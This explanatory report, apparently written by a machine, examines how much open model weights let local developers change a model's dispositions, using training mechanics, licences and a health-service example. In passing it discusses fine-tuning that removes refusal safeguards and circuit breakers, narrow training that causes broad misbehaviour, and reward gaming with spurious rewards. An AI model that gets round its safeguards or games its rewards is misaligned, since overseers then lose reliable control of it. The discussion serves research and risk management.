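# How much control open model weights give local developers over what a model optimises for

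## What a weight release contains and what it means for a model to have an objective

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually don't release the training data or the full training code with it. The parameters, or weights, are numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. An 8-billion-parameter model consists of 8 billion such numbers and a little code and configuration to run them. At two bytes per number, it takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop's disk. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI in the United States have all published open-weight models. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on their developers' servers, and customers use them over the internet.

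The upstream developer is the organisation that trained and released the original model. A local developer is anyone else who adapts the released model for their own users, such as a hospital, a ministry, a language community or a firm. Having the weights lets a local developer do more with the model. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, sorted the uses of language models in published research into eight kinds. Five require the weights, including continued pretraining, compression and merging one model with another. Two more, further training for a particular task and examining a model's internals, mostly require them because closed developers offer only limited access for these uses. The eighth is prompting, which works on any model, and researchers did little else in the 137 papers that relied on closed models.

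*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

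Local developers can therefore get capable models and change every number in them. Whether they can also change what a model optimises for depends on how training produces a model.

### How training produces a model

Training runs in stages. In each stage, a program adjusts the weights in many small steps to raise or lower a quantity called the stage's training objective.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then raises the probability of the token that actually follows by minimising the sum of −log p over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave each one. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this sum and one given 0.05 adds 3.0, so the tokens given low probability influence training most. The result is the base checkpoint, which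 continues text fluently but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same formula but changes the training data. Developers collect example questions with good answers, and the model learns to imitate the answers. The formula has no term for helpfulness or safety, so the people who write the examples determine what counts as a good answer.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. For each answer, it computes d, the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the frozen copy's. It then minimises −log σ(β[d(better) − d(worse)]), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β sets the scale. Because the objective depends only on the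 difference between the two values of d, training can reduce it by making the worse answer less likely without making the better one more likely.

A reward model scores answers so that developers can train another model to produce answers that score highly. It is usually built from a language model, and its own objective is to predict which of two answers a judge will prefer. If answer A scores r(A) and answer B scores r(B), the standard formula puts the probability that a judge prefers A at σ(r(A) − r(B)). A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent.

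In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Researchers call training with such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the model it started from. Training then increases the average reward minus this penalty. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and if β is zero, training optimises the reward alone.

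*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one complete sequence of training stages for a family of models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge, then trained them briefly on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning followed. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the stages up to the base checkpoint took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and everything after it took about nine days. Those later stages produced the post-trained checkpoint, which follows instructions, refuses some requests and reasons step by step.

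A base checkpoint can already contain some assistant training. Olmo's does, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a pretraining mixture that includes multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with written-out reasoning generated by a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, can also happen this early. For its later Nemotron 3.5 models, NVIDIA used 1 trillion tokens of distillation from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model during what *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) classes as pretraining. A local developer who starts from a base checkpoint to avoid the upstream developer's values may therefore avoid only some of them.

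### Three meanings of a model's objective

People use the phrase "the model's objective" for three different things, and the local developer's position differs for each.

One sense of "objective" is the training objective, which is the formula used in a stage of training together with the data or scorer that feeds it. It exists only while training runs. When training stops, the upstream developer has a set of numbers that does not include the formula, the examples or the reward scores, so nobody can find or edit the training objective in the download. A file produced by rewarding honesty would have exactly the same format as one produced by rewarding flattery.

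The weight file contains the model's learned disposition, meaning the behaviour the trained model tends to favour. A model may lean towards long answers, caution about medicines, or treating a decision as one person's to make, because training adjusted the weights so that such answers are probable. This disposition may match the training objective closely or loosely.

Olmo 3 shows that the formula for a training objective does not alone determine how a model behaves. The laboratory made two assistants from its base models, using the same kinds of objective for both: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct replies briefly and directly. Most of the difference came from the examples, preference pairs and tasks used in training. The effect of a training stage also depends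 on what the model has already learned, so someone who reads only the reward formula can badly misjudge what the stage did. Ettinger and colleagues cite earlier findings that when midtraining data happens to contain the test problems, reinforcement learning with a spurious reward can raise test scores as much as the true reward does.

The last meaning of "objective" is the instructions a model receives when it is used. An operator can place a hidden text before every conversation ("You are an assistant for patients of this clinic; keep answers short"), and the user can add further requests. Instructions are easy to change and leave the weights untouched, but their effect ends when someone removes the text. A model follows them only as far as its learned disposition inclines it to, because it learned to follow instructions in post-training.

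A local developer who runs the model has full control over its instructions. Control over the training objective is also close to complete, since the old procedure has ended and any new training pushes up whatever quantity the local developer picks. Control over the disposition is less certain, because new training starts from the old weights and the developer has to find out by experiment whether it moves them far enough. The old disposition can also re-enter through the new objective. A KL penalty discourages the model from departing from its starting point, which is the upstream developer's model. A reward model built from an upstream language model may score answers by standards the local developer did not choose.

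### What a release may contain

The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) divides a model into training data, weights, and the code for preparing the data and running the training. The Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues for releasing all three. A somewhat finer division helps a local developer who wants to change a model's disposition.

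| Item in the release | What a local developer can do with it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-trained checkpoint | Run a working assistant at once, train it further, examine its internals | The developer must build an assistant from a base checkpoint |
| Base checkpoint | Start before most of the assistant training and choose the examples, preferences and rewards afresh | Local training has to work on top of the upstream developer's finished assistant |
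| Training data | Search for what the model read on a subject; repeat a stage with some material removed, added or replaced | The developer can only infer the sources of a disposition from behaviour |
| Reward model | See which answers the upstream developer's scorer favoured; reuse or retrain it | The upstream scoring standard stays hidden, and the developer builds a scorer from another model |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Rerun the practice tasks, drop some, or add local ones in the same format | The developer writes tasks and checks from nothing |
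| Training code and configurations | Repeat a stage with the original settings and change one thing at a time | The developer guesses the settings, and comparisons with the original lose precision |
| Evaluation results and test code | Check that a local copy matches the published scores, and notice damage after retraining | There is no baseline from the upstream developer |

A fully open model comes with weights, training data, code and configurations, so that others can repeat or change the training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) is a study of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, that relied on this access. The researchers downloaded the 1-billion-parameter model from the end of its first pretraining stage, along with the optimiser state, the running averages that a training program keeps beside the weights. They then ran midtraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference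 optimisation and two rounds of reinforcement learning on the laboratory's published datasets, following its published configuration for midtraining. They replaced passages at chosen positions in the midtraining text and left the rest of the sequence unchanged. They also put a control model through post-training with the same settings. A developer with only the final weights can train the model further, but these researchers could also change what it read at an earlier stage and follow the effects through every later one.

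Released checkpoints from the middle of training can also show at which stage a leaning appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examines bias in OLMo 2 models at points throughout pretraining, midtraining and post-training. It also reports that, for the 1-billion-parameter model, the main file in the repository did not match the checkpoint that the documentation identified as final. A local developer who needs to know exactly which training produced a given file should probably check this even for the best-documented releases.

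Anyone who has a model's weights can alter any number in the file. Without the training data and code, however, a developer cannot redo the original training with one thing changed, and has little evidence about which part of the training produced an unwanted leaning. The Open Source Initiative's claim that open weights limit a user's ability to modify a model is therefore accurate only for informed modification. The организation's article *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* also says that "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream", which fits the evidence better because users can change a default if they notice it. The article reports that about 200 models, 0.01 per cent of those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads there, so a handful of upstream developers set the defaults for a great many local developers.

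### What releases usually leave out

Information about training data is the part most often missing from an open release. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for, even though the definition accepts either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it. A local developer who picks a prominent open-weight model will therefore probably be unable to trace where the model's disposition came from.

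Fully open models exist outside that group. Mozilla opens the report with a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists fully open projects from BLOOM in 2022 to Olmo 3 in late 2025. Fully open models need not be much less capable than other models of the same size. Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, scored 96.2 on a standard mathematics test against 95.4 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, though it trailed on one coding test by 83.3 to 90.2. The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 are newer and far larger than either.

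There is a wide middle ground between the two kinds, so Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* recommends judging openness component by component. Lambert's prime example is NVIDIA's Nemotron models, because the company publishes a good amount of the data behind them but not all of it. The release of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, covers most rows of the table above: a base checkpoint, a post-trained checkpoint, the reward model, datasets for pretraining and post-training, reinforcement-learning environments and training recipes. NVIDIA has also published its post-training software under a permissive licence, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes. Such a package may be nearly as useful as a fully open one to a developer who mainly wants to redo the later training stages with local material.

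Even a release this generous can build on another company's model. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists, among other files, the reward model that NVIDIA used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, named Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM. The reward model appears, from its name, to be built on Alibaba's Qwen3. If so, a local developer who reuses it inherits some influence from both companies' training.

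Base checkpoints are missing from more releases than one might expect. The European Open Source AI Index rates the base model's weights and data separately from those of the version people use, since a developer can publish one and withhold the other. In its August 2026 update, the index listed the base model as "unspecified" for several models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model either. In such cases, local developers have to start from the finished assistant, and their training has to work with or against the behaviour it already has.

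### The puzzle, and a case to follow

Local developers can remove some trained behaviour, such as the refusal of certain requests, with little effort, while other dispositions persist through large amounts of retraining. Both kinds are stored as numbers in the same file, so access to the weights cannot explain the difference. It may depend on how early in training a disposition arose, how much training material supports it, or whether the local training examples involve it at all. How much control open weights give depends on which dispositions are easy to remove and which persist.

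Suppose a regional health service wants an assistant to answer questions from patients and carers about treatment choices, discharge from hospital and care at home. It chooses an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on its own equipment. The people it serves mostly make such decisions with relatives, neighbours and local groups, and the service wants the assistant's advice to favour shared decisions.

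A 74-year-old man with a broken hip asks whether he should go to a rehabilitation ward or straight home. The model, as downloaded, sets out the medical considerations and tells him that the choice is his. The service would also like it to suggest that he talk to the daughter who would be looking after him, and to mention the district's volunteer visitors. The service does not want the model to side with relatives against a patient, or to press a patient who has said he wants to decide alone.

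The service could write this into the instructions at use, and for a first trial it probably should. Instructions would change the model's answers in many conversations, but its leaning towards the individual patient would remain, and could still show where the instructions don't cover the case or a long exchange has weakened their effect. The service wants the preference in the model itself, so it needs its own training objective, in the form of example answers or a reward that local people have shaped, and that training must shift the disposition the model inherited. The service decides in advance that the assistant should pass a test of still bringing the family in where the patient would welcome it, with the hidden instructions removed and on questions unlike any in its training examples.

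## Choosing the starting model: training records, licences and built-in limits

The health service has to choose its starting weights before it writes any example answers. This choice affects what the assistant will favour, because a model tends to keep behaviour that local training doesn't target.

When training uses a KL penalty, the starting model's influence is easy to calculate. For a reward r and a penalty of weight β, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to p·exp(r/β), where p is the answer's probability under the starting model. Suppose local judges score answers that bring in the patient's daughter 3β higher than answers that don't. Training then multiplies the odds of those answers by e³, or about 20. A starting model that brought in the daughter 2 per cent of the time ends up doing so 29 per cent of the time, while one that started at 20 per cent reaches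 83 per cent. The service could lower β to raise the first model's figure further, but that model could then drift further from other things it had learned, such as accurate advice about medicines.

### Base checkpoint or finished assistant

A post-trained checkpoint saves a local developer most of the work of making an assistant. It also comes with the upstream developer's preferences about tone, length, caution and who should decide. These preferences differ between model families, and the health service's complaint about its model is about a preference of this kind.

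A base checkpoint lacks most of the assistant training. If given the question from the man with the broken hip, it might write a second patient's question instead of an answer. The service would have to teach it to reply, keep to the subject, refuse some requests, and respond safely when a patient mentions suicide. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to do this takes much less computing than it did for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but good examples take as long to write for a small model as for a large one. Many local developers would probably use published datasets or answers distilled from a larger assistant instead, which would reintroduce some other company's preferences.

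Starting from the base checkpoint also keeps what the model learned in pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that later training struggles to remove it. Switching to the base checkpoint may help a lot if the leaning towards the individual patient comes from the upstream developer's preference pairs, but it won't help much if the leaning comes from the many web pages about patient autonomy in the pretraining data. Where both checkpoints are available, the service can get a rough idea of which is true. It could give the base checkpoint the opening lines of an advice column about the hip case, sample a few hundred continuations, and count how often relatives come into the decision. It could then put the same case to the finished assistant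 and compare the results.

The post-trained checkpoint is probably the better starting point for a service with a few thousand examples and its own modest equipment, with the base checkpoint kept for comparison. The base checkpoint makes more sense for a ministry or language institute that can commission a full set of assistant training data.

Local developers can choose between a base model and a post-trained version only where the upstream developer has published both. Moonshot AI did so for Kimi K2 in 2025, and in *Kimi K2 Base* it recommends the base version to people who "want full control for fine-tuning". Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 in sizes from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, and the newsletter Interconnects reports that some of them have base models. The European Open Source AI Index lists the base version of some models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, as unspecified.

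It is less clear whether the strongest releases of 2026 include a base model. Moonshot AI tags its July release, Kimi K3, as a conversational model, and Amazon gives Ergo the same tag, so the files most people download from both companies are finished assistants. A separate base checkpoint could still exist, so a developer should check the repositories of Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Ergo, GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 4 before planning around one. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, it reported customers' view that open weights "put them in control of their AI", meaning that they can run the model on their own hardware and customise it with their own data. If only the finished assistant is available, customers gain that control after Amazon has already chosen how the assistant should behave.

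### What the licences allow

A licence determines whether a developer may lawfully change the weights, pass the result on, and offer it to others. The main open-weight licences all permit retraining but attach different conditions, which Lambert sorts roughly as follows.

| Type of term | Examples | What it asks of a local developer |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence (MIT) | DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 | Keep the licence notice with every copy |
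| Permissive licence (Apache 2.0) | Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 | Keep the notice, and mark the files it has changed |
| Revenue threshold | Kimi K3, MiniMax M3, Meta's Muse Spark Open, GLM-5.3 | Above a set revenue, reach a separate agreement or, for GLM-5.3, pass a security review |
| Naming duty | Llama 4, Muse Spark Open, Kimi K3 | Show the upstream model's name; for Llama, also use it in the name of any derived model |
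| Acceptable-use policy | Llama, Muse Spark Open, MiniMax M3, Gemma 1 to 3 | Keep to the permitted uses |

The Kimi K3 licence lets anyone "run, deploy, fine-tune, or otherwise modify the Software and create derivative works". Its main restriction concerns "Model as a Service", which means giving third parties access to a model in a way that lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data. A business that does this needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. All revenue counts towards the threshold, so a regional health service could easily exceed it. An assistant for patients would probably still be exempt, because the clause excludes end-user products that only build the model into specific features. But if the service later let neighbouring clinics train its adapted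 model on their own examples, it might well need Moonshot's agreement. Retraining the model would not remove that need, because the clause also covers "derivative works".

Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. K2 used the MIT licence with one change. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2. K3 keeps that duty under its own name and adds the hosting clause. Willison (2026) credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". The Chinese developer Z.ai made a similar change. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, but according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, companies that host the successor and have revenue above $10 billion must now pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves. No hospital has that much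 revenue, but the cloud company it rents from may. A local developer shouldn't assume that the next version of its chosen model will come on the same terms.

Amazon's licence for Ergo deals more directly with what a local developer may change. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the licence allows users to retrain, share and sell the model, but its acceptable-use policy forbids them from deliberately circumventing the model's safeguards. Copies altered to do this already circulate on Hugging Face, and KIberblick considers anyone who uses them to be in breach. A hospital could find it hard to tell whether its own retraining counts as circumvention. Suppose the model declined to discuss usual morphine doses at the end of life, and the hospital trained it to answer relatives who are nursing someone at home. The hospital would see this as correcting the model's objective, but Amazon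 could see it as circumvention. The policy also requires human oversight, testing and notices to users where the model affects medical decisions. Amazon does not intend Ergo for people under 18, or for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, is far too large to run on the service's own machines, but the service might want to use a large model to write example answers for training its small one. Licences also differ in their terms on outputs. The Ergo licence has no rule on whether the model's outputs may be used to train other models. In its Open Model Agreement, NVIDIA (2026) claims no ownership of outputs and tells users they are "free to create and distribute Derivative Works".

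Some licence terms depend on where the developer is based. IntuitionLabs reports that Meta does not license its multimodal Llama 4 models, which accept images as well as text, to individuals living in the EU or companies based there. They may still use products that others build with the models. A European health service therefore couldn't lawfully adapt one of these models under the standard licence, although it could still download the file.

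The terms for Google's Gemma 1 to 3 go further than most because they let Google restrict use of the models remotely. Google can do this easily for a model it hosts, but a copy on a hospital's own server doesn't need a connection to Google. To make the hospital stop using that copy, Google would have to enforce the terms through legal action. Google dropped these terms for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0.

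Lambert notes that many of these custom conditions "have not been tested in court", and that the naming duties have largely never taken hold. It is therefore unclear how a judge would interpret "circumventing safeguards", or whether the hosting clause would cover a public body that shares a model with its neighbours. A small firm might take that risk, but a health service that answers to auditors probably can't, so it has good reason to prefer a model under MIT or Apache 2.0 even if another scores slightly better.

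### Limits meant to survive retraining

A licence can forbid a change but can't prevent it. Refusal training is easy to undo, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Researchers have therefore looked for limits that persist through retraining. One approach is to keep the unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data.

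O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they removed documents about biology with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as ways of modifying viruses. They compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was fewer than one in ten. In one version, they then ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless. The strictest version left out every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text and 9 per cent of the text for the last stage. Running the classifier added less than 1 per cent to the total computation.

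The researchers tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

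The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the test was small. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and each run took about 17 hours on two processors. A well-funded group could train for much longer.

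In a second test, more relevant to ordinary developers, O'Brien and colleagues trained the same models on harmless encyclopaedia text to imitate the routine retraining that organisations do with their own documents. The filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subject did not change. But circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. A health service that trains a model on discharge letters could therefore disable such a safeguard accidentally, and wouldn't notice unless it tested for this.

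Filtering caused no observed loss in unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. A hospital should read that finding narrowly, because the general-knowledge score left out the biology subjects, and a separate score for school and college biology left out virology and medical genetics, which overlapped too much with the filtered material. Casper and colleagues also say that the filters, which erred on the side of removing too much, removed many benign documents. A model filtered this way might know less about infectious disease than a hospital needs, and published scores on general tests might not reveal the gap.

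Filtering a subject out of the training text fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts on the filtered subject, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made their answers worse, but none of the defences withstood retraining and supplied text together. A hospital can benefit from the same weakness by giving a model documents on a subject that its training barely covered. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject to the training text, and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

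It is unclear how far these results extend to larger models. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to compete with leading models of the same size, and Casper and colleagues cite a separate study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing an entire scientific field from the training data can create a durable safeguard, while removing data related to simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests, does not. An upstream developer may therefore be able to withhold a subject much more reliably than it can fix a way of behaving. This is encouraging for the health service, which wants to change how the model gives advice. However, the studies did not test a preference for individual decisions, which may be reflected in far more of the training text than a habit of refusing is.

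### The dispute over limiting downstream control

A public dispute over whether to limit what people do with released weights began in July 2026, after the capabilities of Kimi K3 surprised American developers. On 24 July, Microsoft, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and many other companies published a letter against restricting open-weight models in the United States. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent company not to sign.

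Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open weights let organisations "evaluate and adapt models to their own needs" and avoid dependence on one supplier. Its best argument on safety is that restrictions would weaken defenders. Attackers already use advanced AI, so those who defend hospitals and other institutions need models of comparable strength. The letter adds that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. It concedes that the original developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

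Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in a statement published by the company. He agrees that open weights give customers more control and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban. He disputes the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. He calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

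Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that benefit from free models. Amazon signed the letter and, four months later, released Ergo under a licence that forbids users from circumventing its safeguards, so a company can evidently support open weights without supporting unlimited changes to them.

The biology argument seems to be the stronger one where it applies, because a software update can't protect people exposed to a new virus. It does not apply to most of what local developers want to change, and Amodei's statement calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also accepts that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. The letter calls for protections based on "real and demonstrated harms". The two positions are therefore closer than the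 argument in July suggested. They differ mainly on whether a developer must show that a model is safe before releasing it, or a government must show harm before restricting it.

Neither statement deals with the fact that testing a model before release reveals little about what it can do after someone retrains it. Casper and colleagues therefore want evaluators to tamper with models themselves and test the results. They also give the most concrete evidence of harm, reporting that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, it could restore the earlier version. But it cannot recall its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

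However, Casper and colleagues also hold that free modification allows independent research and spreads power more widely, and they accept that enough retraining can undo any safeguard. Limits can therefore only make a change harder. A broad limit could stop a clinic with one machine and a small budget, while a determined attacker puts in the extra effort to get past it. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, notes that open release lets researchers around the world correct a model's flaws but can also perpetuate them, since nobody can roll back all the existing copies.

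Z.ai took a middle course with GLM-5.3 by delaying the release of the weights because of cybersecurity risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the episode gave both sides credibility. For local developers, a delay is a better compromise than a permanent restriction on changes, because it can give defenders time to prepare and leaves developers free to retrain the model afterwards.

### A checklist for the health service

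- **Checkpoint.** Start from a post-trained model of about 8 billion parameters whose developer has also published the base version. Qwen3.5 is a family to look at first, if the size the service wants is one of those with a base model.
- **Training records.** Find out what the developer has published about the training data and the preference pairs. If the service needs to know where the leaning towards individual decisions came from, a fully open model of similar size may be worth some loss in ability.
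- **Licence.** Prefer MIT or Apache 2.0, and store a copy of the licence with the weights. For any other licence, check the terms on medical use, on patients under 18, on developers in the service's own country, and on sharing the adapted model with other clinics.
- **Safeguard clauses.** List the refusals the service expects to change, such as those about pain relief at the end of life, and get written advice if the licence forbids circumventing safeguards.
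- **Missing knowledge.** Before training, have clinicians question the model on infections, vaccines and inherited conditions. Where it does badly, give it reference documents during use, since a small amount of retraining may not fill the gap.
- **Side effects.** Record how the model responds to dangerous requests before any local training, and repeat the same test after every round, including rounds that have nothing to do with safety.

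## Training on local examples: how fast expressed values move and whether the change lasts

Once the health service has chosen a starting model, it can write the training examples. Suppose clinicians, patients and carers write 2,000 answers of about 300 tokens each, in which the assistant explains the medical facts and suggests involving relatives or neighbours where the patient would welcome it. The answers total about 600,000 tokens, whereas Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. The service needs to know whether so little text can change what the assistant advises, and whether the change will survive later training, such as an update on new clinical guidelines.

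### What one example changes

At each position in an answer, the model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning raises the score of the example's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that token's current probability. It lowers the score of each other token in proportion to its probability.

Suppose the model has written "Before you decide, you could" and three words are possible: "weigh" (the risks) at 70 per cent, "ask" (your surgeon) at 20 per cent and "talk" (to your daughter) at 10 per cent. The training example continues with "talk". A step of size 1 adds 0.9 to the score for "talk" and takes 0.7 from "weigh" and 0.2 from "ask". The probabilities become 46 per cent for "weigh", 22 per cent for "ask" and 32 per cent for "talk". Real steps are much smaller, but they also reduce the most probable wording the most. They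 adjust weights that all answers share, so an example about hips also changes answers about knees.

Preference optimisation trains a model on the difference between two answers, so a pair changes the model's stance only if its answers differ in that stance. If both answers to the hip question leave the decision to the patient and the preferred one is only warmer in tone, training makes the model warmer. The preferred answer pushes their shared stance up and the rejected answer pushes it down, so the effects largely cancel.

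### Adapters and full retraining

A local developer can apply either method to all the weights or to an adapter. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay frozen. For each chosen weight matrix, training adjusts two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. The adapter's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 131,000, which is 0.8 per cent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so the developer can easily compare the model with and without it.

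In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, Malíčková (2026) aimed to use adapters to create a "Socratic" assistant that questions people instead of going along with them, a change much like the one the health service wants. Malíčková trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen3, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,458 conversations and then on 440 preference pairs. In a typical pair, someone makes excuses, the preferred answer asks a probing question, and the rejected answer is wordy and compliant.

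In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a rank-16 adapter, with about 0.9 per cent as many parameters as the full model, predicted held-out conversations best. A rank-8 adapter had too little capacity, and a rank-32 adapter fitted accidental details of the training examples. Progress became steadier after about 730 examples. Two or three passes through the data worked best, and with more passes the model began to memorise the examples. The questioning manner carried over to languages outside the preference training, such as Spanish and English, though it weakened in languages with very different grammar. Most of the project's roughly 50,000 processor-hours went on searching for good settings across more than 400 training jobs, so a developer who starts from those settings would need far fewer.

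The evidence that the training worked is weaker than the evidence about adapter size. Malíčková measured questioning by the share of replies that end in a question mark, across 18 scenarios in seven languages, so a lecture that ends with "Does that help?" would count as questioning. The health service could make the same mistake by counting answers that mention a relative, since a model can learn to add "and do talk to your family" to every answer.

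An adapter is probably enough for training a model on 2,000 examples of a way of giving advice. Full retraining makes more sense for turning a base checkpoint into an assistant with hundreds of thousands of examples, because a small adapter may not have room for everything the model must learn. The two methods can also differ in their side effects. Narrow training on harmful examples can make a model misbehave broadly, and *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) traces much of this misbehaviour in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to one direction in the model's internal activity. Whether training draws on that direction depends on the training method, so a developer who has tested an adapter and then switches to full retraining should repeat the tests.

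### How fast expressed values move

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed record of values changing during training. The researchers fully retrained four base models, Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion, on two public sets of example answers, neither of which was meant to teach values. WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, supplied about 256,000 training examples. Alpaca contains about 52,000 instructions and answers generated by a language model, of which the researchers used about 47,000.

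The researchers asked each saved version of a model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They took the questions from a collection written by people in 75 countries and removed the purely factual ones. Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92 per cent. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93 per cent of 25,000 cases.

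Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of each of the three stances. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability from the start of training to the end. Drift time is the fraction of training steps that pass before that probability comes within the 95 per cent confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same model on Alpaca raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. Changes were also generally larger and faster on WildChat for the other models and topics.

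A drift time of 0.09 is a small share of training, but with three passes through WildChat in batches of 128, it corresponds to about 540 steps and 69,000 examples, many more than a hospital could write. However, the researchers saved a version only every 500 steps on WildChat, so the shift may have happened considerably earlier than they could detect. They also started from base checkpoints, and the speed of change could be different in a finished assistant, which already has a settled way of answering.

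### Whose stance the examples carry

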